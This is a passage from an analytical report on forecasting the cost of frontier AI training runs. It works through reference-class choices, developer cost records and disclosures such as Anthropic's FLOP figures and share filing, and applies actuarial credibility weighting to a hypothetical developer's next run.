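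| Study and class | Runs | Growth per year | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all notable systems | 124 | 3.2× | 10× | 316× |
| Epoch AI, large-scale systems only | 25 | 1.6× | 2.5× | 10× |
| Cottier and colleagues, top ten, amortized cost | 41 | 2.4× | 5.8× | 80× |
| Cottier and colleagues, top ten, rental prices | 36 | 2.5× | 6.3× | 98× |
| Cottier and colleagues, top ten, without TPU runs | 22 | 3.0× | 9.0× | 243× |

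The studies used different costing methods. The 2023 estimates came from dividing each run's FLOP by the FLOP a dollar would buy on the general trend in GPU prices, assuming that every developer achieved 35 percent utilization and replaced its hardware after two years. Cottier and colleagues used the prices of particular chips and added servers, networking and energy. In their study, however, switching from amortized cost to rental prices roughly doubled the costs but barely changed the growth rate.

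The choice of reference class seems to matter more. The 124 systems go back to 2009, when the fitted cost of a typical system was two cents, and many were never near the frontier. Epoch AI also fitted a line to 25 large-scale systems from late 2015 onwards, which are much closer to frontier runs, and found that costs grew only 1.6-fold a year. The 2023 study therefore contains growth rates both above and below 2.4-fold a year.

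Its two trend lines also conflict when extended to 2030. The average notable system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one only $80 million, although large-scale systems are by definition bigger. The study attributes the slow large-scale growth mainly to a few very expensive early systems, including DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which raise the early end of the line. Its author expected spending growth to slow and, after further adjustments, used the lower rate for the long-range forecast. On that forecast, the cost of the largest run would first exceed 1 percent of 2021 US GDP in 2040, compared with 2032 at the all-systems rate.

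Dropping the TPU runs raises estimated growth from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold. TPU costs are partly guesses, so removing them may remove error. But TPUs are Google's chips, so dropping them also removes most of Google's runs, and the higher rate may reflect faster growth at the other developers. The published rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Choosing the class

A practical advantage of selecting the top ten models by compute is that the list depends only on whether the database contains the largest models, while a percentile cutoff also depends on how many small models it contains. Cottier and colleagues found similar growth rates with the top 3, 5 and 20, which suggests that the growth estimate is not very sensitive to the number of models selected. The estimated cost level is still sensitive to it, since the three largest runs at any time will normally cost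 more on average than the twenty largest.

But this rule selects runs by their outcome. Compute largely determines cost, so a run enters the class only if it turned out to be large. Suppose the deviations of all serious attempts at a frontier model had a standard deviation of 0.3, and only the upper half made the list. The listed runs would average 0.24 above the true centre, making the prior about 1.7 times too high. Their standard deviation would be only 0.18, so the prior would also be too narrow. Selection into the database works in the same direction. Models enter it for reasons such as record benchmark results, heavy citation or wide use, so an expensive run with disappointing results may never appear.

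A forecaster can avoid this by choosing runs based on facts known before they started, such as the developer's funding or the size of its cluster. Restricting the class to well-funded laboratories works if the funding came before the run. If a laboratory raised billions because an earlier model succeeded, its later runs belong in the class, but the earlier one does not. The restriction also removes academic and small corporate projects, which have less money available than a frontier developer. It will leave fewer runs, and Oxford Global Projects treats 20 projects as the minimum for a usable class.

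Using only runs from the last three years keeps the reference class relevant but makes the growth rate almost impossible to estimate. If the 41 runs were evenly spaced over eight years, a three-year window would hold about 15, and the interval for the slope would be more than four times as wide, running from no growth to almost sixfold growth a year. Estimating growth from the full period and using the recent runs to set the level and the scatter is better. If the recent runs drift steadily away from the long-run line, the growth rate has probably changed and the older runs should count for less.

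*Chinese developers* are a harder case because a few of their runs could differ greatly from the rest. GPT-4 cost about $80 million at rental prices, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring that to roughly $400 million by December 2024. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is one seventieth of that. GPT-4 was unusually expensive, but even if the typical run cost less than half as much, V3 would be at about a thirtieth of the trend. Adding one such run to a class of 20 with a standard deviation of 0.3 would lower the centre by only 15 percent but raise the standard deviation to 0.44. That one run would make the prior for an American developer much wider, though it may have little bearing on that developer's costs.

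Transport forecasters face a similar choice about whether to pool British and foreign projects. Oxford Global Projects pooled them unless it found a statistically significant difference. It recommended separate cost figures for British roads, for which it had about 200 projects. It had only six British bridge and tunnel projects, with an average overrun of 60 percent, compared with 28 percent internationally. This difference was not statistically significant, so Oxford Global Projects pooled the projects but warned that the data were scarce. With so few projects, a test can miss even a large difference, and the same would be true of a handful of Chinese training runs.

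A reasonable compromise is to fit one growth rate to all developers and allow Chinese developers a separate level. The Chinese runs are then needed only to estimate an average, which a few runs can do roughly, while the larger group provides the growth rate. The two groups' growth rates may differ in reality, but a few Chinese runs over two or three years are not enough to detect a difference.

### Leaving out the developer's own runs

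Most leading developers already appear in any list of frontier runs. If a forecaster builds the prior from the whole list and then combines it with the developer's record, the developer's runs count twice, first by moving the reference trend towards the developer's own average and then as the record itself.

The size of the error is easy to work out if the class average is a simple mean of the runs after adjustment for date. Suppose the forecast gives the record a weight of Z and the class a weight of 1 − Z, and m of the n runs in the class are the developer's own. The record's true weight is then:

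Z + (1 − Z) × m ÷ n

If the reference prior includes the developer's own runs, the developer's record gets more weight than intended. With an intended weight of 0.5, the true weight is 0.575 for a developer that supplied 3 of 20 runs and 0.68 for one that supplied 15 of 41. If the second developer's average was 0.2 above everyone else's in log10 units and the trend without its runs was $100 million, the forecast would be $137 million instead of $126 million.

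That shift is small compared with the other uncertainties. But double counting also makes the prior and the record agree more closely than they should, and a forecaster may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The remedy is to remove the developer's runs and refit the trend before calculating deviations, so each developer needs its own reference prior. Similarly, Cottier and colleagues excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on their list to avoid counting the same training cost twice.

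Leaving out a developer's own runs can change the prior considerably if the developer has many runs on the list. The class without TPU runs is a rough stand-in for one without Google's. It has only 22 runs, and its trend grows 3.0-fold a year. Starting from the same level, that trend would be 56 percent higher than the full class's after two years.

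## The developer's own record of past runs

A hypothetical developer has finished three flagship runs a year apart and plans a fourth for a year after the third. Under the reference trend, the cost of a typical run grows 2.4-fold a year and will reach $500 million by the time of the fourth run.

| Run | Trend at its date | Cost | Cost ÷ trend | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $36 million | $36 million | 1 | 0 |
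| Second | $87 million | $347 million | 4 | 0.6 |
| Third | $208 million | $417 million | 2 | 0.3 |

The second run was the furthest above the trend, although the third cost more in dollars. The deviations have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so this developer has typically spent twice the trend. On that basis, its next run will cost about $1 billion.

Student's t distribution gives the 90% interval for the next run's deviation:

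0.3 ± 2.92 × 0.3 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.3 ± 1.01

Since 10^1.01 is about ten, the interval runs from about $100 million to $10 billion. Much of that width comes from estimating the scatter from only three runs. If the forecaster knew the scatter was 0.3, the interval would shrink to between $270 million and $3.7 billion. A reference prior with a standard deviation of 0.6, the figure derived from Cottier and colleagues' data, would give an interval from about $50 million to $4.9 billion. On a log scale, that is almost as wide as the interval from the developer's record alone, and its centre is half as high.

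### Records of real developers

Few developers publish enough to fill in such a table. The figures below mix dollars with FLOP, and most of them come from outsiders.

| Developer | Run | Released | Cost or computing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million amortized, about $80 million at rental prices | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $130 million to $1.2 billion at rental prices | Outside estimate |
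| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less computing than GPT-4.5 | Outside estimate |
| Meta | OPT-175B | May 2022 | $1.98 million at a rental price | Disclosed |
| Meta | Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Disclosed |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Outside estimate |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A few tens of millions of dollars, below 10²⁶ FLOP | Company statement, reported by a writer |

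Meta's two runs show how far one developer can move relative to the trend. At 40 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, Llama 3 405B would have cost about $53 million, or 27 times as much as OPT-175B. A trend growing 2.5-fold a year would have risen only about 7.5-fold between the two releases. Meta's deviation therefore rose by about 0.55, nearly as much as the hypothetical developer's did between its first and second runs.

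OpenAI looks steadier, at least from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4's cost of $80 million had grown 2.5-fold a year for 23 months, it would have reached $465 million. The midpoint of the range for GPT-4.5, on a logarithmic scale, is about $390 million, so the two runs seem to have similar deviations from the trend. But the range is so wide that GPT-4.5's deviation could be anywhere from 0.55 below GPT-4's to 0.4 above it, and GPT-4's cost is uncertain too.

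*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* gives a second estimate for GPT-4.5, putting its pretraining compute at 100 to 200 times that of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which each used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly $420 million to $840 million under the assumptions used for Llama 3. This estimate falls within the earlier range, but it adds less support than it might seem to, because both estimates appear to depend on guesses about how many H100s OpenAI could use in 2024. If those guesses are wrong, both estimates are probably wrong.

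GPT-5 then broke the pattern, using less compute than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. Extending OpenAI's own growth rate would have overestimated GPT-5's pretraining compute by a factor of at least 1.7, and by more than 3 if the lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right.

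### Missing, mixed and repeated runs

Outsiders know about the runs that end in a release. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 anyway. If it had shelved the model, the public record would not include what was probably the company's most expensive run up to then.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model has a pretraining loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model (lower is better). An outsider can't tell from these losses what the models cost or whether the unreleased ones required larger runs.

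Leaving out abandoned runs does little harm to a forecast of what the next *released* model's final run will cost, since the record then contains only final runs of released models. It does more harm to a budget, which must also cover failed runs. Suppose a developer abandons one large run in four, on average halfway through. For every three runs that lead to a release, it also pays for half of a failed one, which adds about 17 percent to the total cost.

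Counting a mid-size model as a flagship causes a different error. Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, and 机器之心 names four models that went through the later stages of training together. From smallest to largest, they are Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Only the largest belongs in a record of flagship runs, but the best public cost figure for any Claude model is for a mid-size one. In a statement to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and that future models would be much bigger.

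If the hypothetical developer's record also included a mid-size model that cost a fifth of the trend value, a deviation of −0.7, the mean would fall from 0.3 to 0.05 and the central forecast from $1 billion to $560 million. The standard deviation would nearly double, to 0.56, and the 90% interval would widen from tenfold either way to almost thirtyfold, even though the record would contain one more run.

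Several releases can also come from one pretraining run. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, which suggests but doesn't prove that they came from the same run. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining. If the hypothetical developer had released two models from its second run and the forecaster entered both at 0.6, the interval would narrow from tenfold to less than sixfold either way without any new information.

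### Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026

The most serious problem with outside estimates is that they can all be wrong in the same direction. Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of this in December 2026, during an argument about how to slow AI development. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's pretraining losses and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's losses, going back to the first Claude model.

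The same post disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN. That limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and it applies to some models that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress. McCandlish posted his remark about outsiders' overestimates to X the same day as that post.

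Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The company had a regulatory reason to publish them, because the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws misses most of its recent releases. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, and it expects that change to affect its own models more than those of most other developers.

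The limit may not hold for Anthropic's flagship runs. Nesov thinks it probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, but that Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 could have exceeded it.

A limit on FLOP also can't be converted precisely into dollars. The earlier estimate of $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP was based on 40 percent utilization throughout. If a fifth of the operations were instead done in reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the same run would cost about $225 million. Anthropic also trains and serves its models on several makes of chip, which differ in price and speed.

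### How one assumption spreads through many estimates

The disclosure led Nesov to revise an estimate in public, which shows where such numbers come from. Nesov had put the pretraining of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reasoning starts from what Anthropic charges customers. An assumed profit margin gives the cost of serving the model, and an assumed efficiency for the chips that serve it gives the number of parameters active for each token. An assumed ratio of training tokens to active parameters then gives the size of the dataset. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so:

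FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The original estimate was 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the assumed serving efficiency, which allowed only about 450 billion active parameters at the same prices, and halved the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter. The revised estimate is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under Anthropic's limit and about a quarter of the original.

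The implied hardware fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format and now assumes a 16-bit one, in which an H100 performs half as many operations per second. Each operation therefore costs twice as much. This difference doesn't appear in published FLOP counts. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* makes no adjustment for number formats, according to its notes. Its compilers use the developer's own FLOP figure if there is one, and otherwise calculate the total from evidence such as chip-hours. A forecaster who converts those totals to dollars needs to know, or guess, the format.

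An estimator who uses the same serving efficiency and the same token ratio for every model from one developer makes the same mistake every time. The effect on the average of n runs depends on two kinds of error:

variance of the average's error = (variance of separate errors ÷ n) + variance of the shared error

Suppose the error shared by all runs and the separate error in each run both have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units, or a factor of two. The total error is then 0.42 for one run, 0.35 for an average of three, and 0.305 for an average of thirty. Averaging more runs reduces the separate errors but leaves the shared error at 0.3.

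If outsiders had overestimated all three of the hypothetical developer's costs by a factor of two, the true deviations would be −0.3, 0.3 and 0. The centre of the forecast should then have been $500 million instead of $1 billion. This error could not be detected from the record, because the scatter would still be 0.3 and the interval would still extend by a factor of ten in either direction.

The effect of overestimating Anthropic's costs depends on whether the estimates for other developers contain the same error. If outsiders overestimate every developer's costs twofold, the reference trend is also doubled, so Anthropic's deviations from it are correct and only the final dollar figure is wrong. If they overestimate only Anthropic's costs, its deviations are too high and the forecaster mistakes an efficient developer for a heavy spender. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently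 than its peers, which favours the second possibility but can't settle the question.

One run with a known cost can help more than several extra estimates. The forecaster can estimate that run's cost by the usual method, divide the true cost by the estimate, and multiply the estimates for the other runs by that ratio. The correction will be rough because the ratio also includes error specific to that run. It also assumes that the method is wrong by a similar factor for every run, which becomes doubtful when a developer changes its chips or how it trains.

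### What Anthropic's share filing adds

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing gives audited-style company totals, which outsiders previously had to estimate, but doesn't break them down by run. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and had revenue of $11.6 billion.

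Anthropic is also committed to spending far more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 and 2027, under contracts lasting from one to 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a total of $630 billion across seven contracts, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion. The totals probably include different agreements. For example, Anthropic has also begun leasing equipment for its own data centers, with payments of $125 billion over five years.

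By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of its commitments by value, so it owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the chips. If customers want less than Anthropic expected, a large training run on idle chips adds almost nothing to its bills, so the company may choose a bigger run than it had planned. If demand is strong, the same run takes chips away from paying customers. The likely size of the run therefore depends on demand, even though a run of a given size has the same rental-equivalent cost in both cases.

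The commitments also cover many years and many uses. A $417 billion total is $83 billion a year if the contracts last five years on average, and $42 billion if they last ten. Some of that will pay for serving customers and some for research. At the companies with published figures, final training runs have accounted for less than half of research computing. Company spending can also grow much faster than individual runs. According to You's figures, Anthropic's spending on computing had reached about 90 times its 2023 rate by the third quarter of 2026, yet most of the models it released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

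The company itself may provide better data on the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is how a laboratory allocates its computing. With a regular series of this data, forecasters would no longer have to rely on other companies' figures for the split, though they would still have to divide the training share among individual runs.

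A company's total computing spending is most useful for ruling out the highest costs in a forecast. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends $5.6 billion a quarter on all its computing, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, and its next run will last three months. The run can't cost more than about $5.6 billion unless the developer obtains more chips. The record-only forecast gives an 8 percent chance that the run will cost more than that, and its interval extends to $10 billion. A forecaster who knows the company's spending can move most of that 8 percent to lower costs. The spending figure is much less useful for narrowing the range below $5.6 billion, because the developer could afford either a $200 million run or a $2 billion run.

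## Credibility weighting: how much to trust a few runs

The hypothetical developer's three runs cost twice the reference trend on average. The trend alone implies that the fourth run will cost $500 million, while the developer's record implies $1 billion. Actuaries have studied how to weigh a short record against a broader trend since the 1910s, when they had to set rates for the new workers' compensation insurance. Neither their texts nor the training-cost studies by Cottier and colleagues and by Denain and Wu apply the resulting formulas to training runs, so this report combines the two literatures itself to make the forecast.

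The closest actuarial method comes from car insurance. Ohlsson, a statistician at both Stockholm University and a Swedish insurer, uses a regression to predict claims from known features, then multiplies the prediction by a credibility-weighted factor. For training runs, the trend replaces the regression, and the developer's deviation from it replaces the factor.

### Mowbray's test and the square-root rule

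An employer's accident record is partly luck, so the actuary Albert Mowbray calculated how much data an insurer needs to set a dependable rate. His 1914 paper, *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?*, calls a rate dependable if it has a high probability of falling within a chosen distance of the true rate. In one example, an insurer that wants a 90 percent chance of coming within 10 percent of the true rate for temporary disability, which affects 5.5 percent of workers a year, needs a year's records of 4,605 workers. For fatal accidents, which affect 0.06 percent of workers a year, it needs records of 448,264 workers.

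Actuaries turned this test into *limited-fluctuation credibility*. A customer with enough claims gets a credibility factor, Z, of 1, so the insurer ignores the class rate. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give 1,082 claims as a common standard, which provides a 90 percent chance that the number of claims is within 5 percent of its expected value. A customer with fewer claims gets partial credibility:

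Z = √(n ÷ n₀)

Here n is the customer's number of claims and n₀ is the number required for full credibility. With the square root, the customer's data add as much random variation to the rate as the insurer would accept from a customer with n₀ claims.

To apply the rule to training runs, let σ be the standard deviation of a developer's runs around its own long-run average, and let ε be the error the forecaster will tolerate, both in base-10 logarithms. For a 90 percent chance of meeting the tolerance, the standard is:

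n₀ = (1.645 × σ ÷ ε)²

With σ at 0.3, a forecaster who tolerates an error of a factor of two needs 2.7 runs. The developer has three, so Z is 1 and the forecast is $1 billion. A forecaster who tolerates only 10 percent needs 142 runs, so Z is 0.15 and the forecast is about $550 million. Changing the tolerance moves the forecast almost all the way from the record to the trend. The calculation doesn't include how well the trend predicts costs.

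The derivation of the square-root rule in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* assumes that the class rate has little or no variance. This assumption does the most harm when data are sparse. It matters less for an insurer with thousands of claims, because the class rate gets little weight. With three runs, the class rate may get most of the weight, so the forecaster needs to know how reliable it is.

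Mayerson (1964), in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, complained that actuaries had never faced the question "How much confidence do I have in the current rate?" Philbrick (1981), in *An Examination of Credibility Concepts*, found the same gap in Laurence Longley-Cook's standard introduction to the subject. Longley-Cook wrote that credibility depends on the value of prior knowledge, but his formula for full credibility used only the observations.

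According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Credibility theory*, this branch of the theory faded around 1960. Insurers kept using the rule, and Mahler and Dean argue that it has been useful for decades even though its standards are arbitrary. That argument is fair for insurers, who have plenty of claims data.

### Whitney's weighted average

Four years after Mowbray's paper, Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, also took the quality of the class into account. Whitney used the example of a machine shop whose accident record might be better or worse than the average for machine shops. Whitney argued that the right balance between the shop's record and the class rate depends on the size of that record, the level of hazard, how much the true risks of machine shops differ, and how reliable the class rate is.

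After some simplification, the weight on the shop's own record came out as:

Z = expected claims ÷ (expected claims + K)

This weight rises towards 1 as the record grows but never reaches it. In Whitney's derivation, K depends on the spread of true risks within the class, so if the shops in a class are very similar, K is large and each shop's record gets little weight. But measuring that spread for every trade was impractical in 1918, so Whitney concluded that actuaries would have to set K by judgement.

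### Bühlmann's derivation

The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived a formula of the same form in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) by minimizing the average squared error. His derivation requires assumptions only about averages and variances, not about the shape of any distribution.

Applied to training runs, the model assumes that a developer has a fixed long-run average deviation from trend, θ. Each run's deviation is θ plus a random amount that averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent across runs. The developer is a random member of the reference class, in which θ averages zero and has variance τ². The run-to-run variance σ² measures how much a developer's runs vary around its own average, and the between-developer variance τ² measures how much those averages differ among developers. The model also assumes that the forecaster knows the trend and both variances.

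Let d̄ be the average deviation of the developer's n runs. The forecast of θ is Z × d̄, and its error has two parts:

Z × d̄ − θ = Z × (d̄ − θ) − (1 − Z) × θ

The difference d̄ − θ is the luck left in the average of n runs, and its variance is σ² ÷ n. Since that luck is unrelated to θ, the average squared error is:

Z² × σ² ÷ n + (1 − Z)² × τ²

The first term is the cost of trusting a noisy record and grows with Z. The second is the cost of ignoring a real difference between developers and shrinks as Z grows. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to Z is zero:

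Z × σ² ÷ n = (1 − Z) × τ²

Solving for Z gives the credibility factor:

Z = n ÷ (n + k), where k = σ² ÷ τ²

Philbrick explains the two variances with four marksmen who aim at different points on a target. One of them, chosen at random and hidden from the observer, fires a shot, and the observer has to guess where that person's next shot will land. The more accurately the marksmen shoot and the farther apart they aim, the more weight the observer should give the first shot.

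Some of the assumptions are doubtful for training runs. A developer's θ may change when it raises money or redesigns its training methods, which the next section covers. The developer must also be a random member of the class, not one chosen because its spending looked unusual. The squared error is on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as being as bad as a forecast of half the true cost.

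### The forecast for the fourth run

Take σ as 0.3, which happens to match the scatter of the developer's own three runs, and τ as 0.25. With a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of developers would then have long-run averages within a factor of 1.8 of the trend. The credibility factor follows directly:

k = 0.3² ÷ 0.25² = 0.09 ÷ 0.0625 = 1.44

Z = 3 ÷ (3 + 1.44) = 0.68

The forecast deviation is 0.68 × 0.3, or 0.20, and 10^0.20 is about 1.6. The central forecast is therefore 1.6 times the $500 million trend, or about $800 million.

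The range depends on the remaining uncertainty about θ and on how much a single run varies around θ. After three runs, the variance of θ has fallen from τ² to (1 − Z) × τ², which is 0.020. Adding σ² gives a variance of 0.110 for the next run, or a standard deviation of 0.33. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.33 = 0.55 in each direction, which is a factor of 3.5. It therefore runs from about $230 million to $2.8 billion.

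The table shows how the forecast would change with the length of the record if the average deviation were 0.3 each time.

| Developer's own runs | Z | Central forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $500 million | $110 million to $2.2 billion (4.4-fold either way) |
| One | 0.41 | $660 million | $170 million to $2.6 billion (3.9-fold) |
| Three | 0.68 | $800 million | $230 million to $2.8 billion (3.5-fold) |
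| Ten | 0.87 | $910 million | $280 million to $3.0 billion (3.3-fold) |

Three runs raise the central forecast by 60 percent but narrow the interval only slightly. Even a forecaster who knew θ exactly would have an interval extending a factor of 3.1 either way. The record is more useful for judging the chance of an expensive run, as it raises the probability that the fourth run costs more than $1 billion from 22 percent under the prior to 38 percent.

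The $800 million is a median, and the mean is about $1.1 billion. The chance that the run costs more than $5.6 billion, the developer's assumed quarterly spending on all computing, is only about half a percent, down from 8 percent in the forecast based on the developer's record alone. The spending limit therefore now makes little difference to the forecast.

This prior assumes a narrower class of runs than Cottier and colleagues' full set. Its standard deviation, √(σ² + τ²), is 0.39, compared with 0.6 for theirs.

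The calculation also treats the reference trend as exact. Whitney's fuller formula gave a customer's record more weight when the class rate was based on little data, and the same adjustment works here. If the trend could be off by the same amount at every date, and that error has a standard deviation of 0.15, the forecaster adds 0.15² to τ². This raises Z to 0.74 and the central forecast to about $830 million. An error in the trend's growth rate needs separate treatment because it grows between the developer's past runs and its next one.

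### When the formula gives the Bayesian answer

Bayes' theorem combines a prior distribution with new data to give an updated distribution. If θ and the run-to-run variation are both normally distributed, the updated mean of θ is exactly Z × d̄. The weight on each source is one divided by its variance, which is 3 ÷ 0.09, or 33.3, for the three runs and 1 ÷ 0.0625, or 16, for the prior. The runs' share of the total weight is 33.3 ÷ 49.3, which is again 0.68.

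The prior therefore counts for as much as k of the developer's own runs, in this case 1.44. Mayerson used the same idea for accident rates. If an actuary believes that 10 percent of customers have an accident each year, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, that prior counts for as much as 3,597 customer-years of data. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, it counts for only 222.

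For other distributions, Bühlmann's formula is the closest straight-line approximation to the Bayesian answer, as Mahler and Dean explain, but it can be noticeably off. Suppose developers came in only two kinds, with long-run deviations of 0.25 and −0.25. Both τ and Z would be unchanged, at 0.25 and 0.68. But if a developer's three runs had an average deviation of 0.3, it would be about 150 times as likely to be the expensive kind as the cheaper kind, and the Bayesian forecast would be about $880 million instead of $800 million. Establishing such a pattern would take data from far more developers than exist, so the normal model is a reasonable default.

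### Kahneman and Tversky's correction

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), the paper behind reference class forecasting, contains a very similar rule. It describes an editor who thinks a manuscript is among the best 5 percent. If asked to predict the book's sales, the editor will probably place them in the top 5 percent too. Since sales are hard to predict, the best forecast lies between that figure and the average for similar books.

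After setting up the reference class, the forecaster makes an intuitive forecast, judges how predictable the outcome is, and moves the forecast towards the class average accordingly. If r is the correlation between the evidence and the outcome, the last step is:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive forecast − class average)

This gives the same result as the credibility formula when both use the same variances. Across developers, the averages of three runs have a standard deviation of √(0.0625 + 0.03), or 0.304, so the running example's average of 0.3 is 0.99 standard deviations above the trend. An intuitive forecaster would also place the next run 0.99 standard deviations above the trend. Single runs vary more than averages, so that forecast is 0.385 above the trend, or $1.2 billion. The correlation between a three-run average and the next run is 0.53. Multiplying 0.385 by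 0.53 gives 0.20, which again puts the forecast at $800 million.

Credibility theory calculates the amount of correction from variances, whereas Kahneman and Tversky base it on an expert's judgement of predictability when there are no suitable data. Their rule can therefore also correct an engineer's hunch about the next run. They warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, and a poor judgement of predictability would produce a poor correction.

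### A test on baseball players

*Shrinkage* means moving individual averages towards a group average. In a well-known test of it, Efron and Morris (1975, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*) took the batting averages of 18 major league players after 45 times at bat in the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's average for the rest of the season.

Efron and Morris used a method developed by Charles Stein and Willard James, which estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data. It gave each player's own record a weight of 0.21 and the group average a weight of 0.79. They measured errors on a transformed scale that gave every player's average about the same random variance. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, a reduction by a factor of 3.5. The shrunken average was closer to the truth for 15 of the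 18 players.

One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, who was batting .400. The method predicted .290 and he hit .346, which was slightly closer to .400. Efron and Morris had deliberately included an exceptional hitter, and Clemente's earlier seasons had already shown that he did not belong near the group average. A variant that limited how far any one estimate could move predicted .334 for him and reduced the total error further, to about a quarter of the original.

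Stein's method guarantees a lower expected error for the group as a whole, but not for each member. For a single very unusual player, the expected squared error could be 4.6 times that of the player's own average. A forecaster with only one developer to consider can't rely on a low average error across a group of eighteen, and should therefore use any solid evidence that the developer is unusual when choosing the reference class.

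The test was also easier than forecasting training costs because the random variation in 45 at-bats can be calculated from the rules of probability, all the players had the same amount of data, and the outcomes were on record by October.

### Runs with unequal evidence

A disclosed cost should count for more than an outsider's estimate. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the formula to cover differences of this kind. Their problem was a customer whose size changes, such as a delivery firm with 9 vehicles one year and 15 the next. The average loss per vehicle is more reliable in the second year, so that year gets 15 units of weight and the first gets 9. The credibility factor then uses the total weight, m, in place of the number of years:

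Z = m ÷ (m + k)

For training runs, let a disclosed run have a weight of 1. An estimated run varies around θ because of both run-to-run variation and estimation error, so its weight is:

weight = σ² ÷ (σ² + variance of the estimation error)

If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two, the weight is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. Two estimated runs then count as much as one disclosed run. If outsiders had estimated all three of the developer's costs, the total weight would be 1.5, Z would be 0.51 and the forecast would fall to $710 million.

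The weights also change the average. Suppose the developer had disclosed the cost of its second run, at four times the trend, and outsiders had estimated the other two. The weighted average deviation would be:

(0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.375

With a total weight of 2, Z is 0.58 and the forecast is about $830 million.

Efron and Morris applied the method to rates of toxoplasmosis, an infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the lowest measured rate was 66.5 percent below expectation, but its data were poor, so the method moved its estimate to 14 percent below. Another city with much better data started at 29.6 percent below and moved only to 22.5 percent, which made its estimated rate the lower of the two. Similarly, a developer's estimated costs may be the most extreme only because outsiders know the least about that developer.

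The half-weight for an estimated run is valid only if the errors are independent, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the runs share. With a shared error of variance s² and no other estimation error, the credibility factor is:

Z = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n + s²)

With s at 0.3, Z for three runs is 0.34 instead of 0.51, and the forecast is about $630 million. Even an unlimited number of such runs would raise Z only to 0.41, the same as for a single disclosed run. This formula applies when the reference class doesn't contain the same error.

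The forecaster could also count estimation error twice. A σ measured from outsiders' estimates already includes the errors in those estimates, so the forecaster should subtract the error variance from σ² before calculating the weights and the interval for the next run's true cost.

### Estimating the two variances

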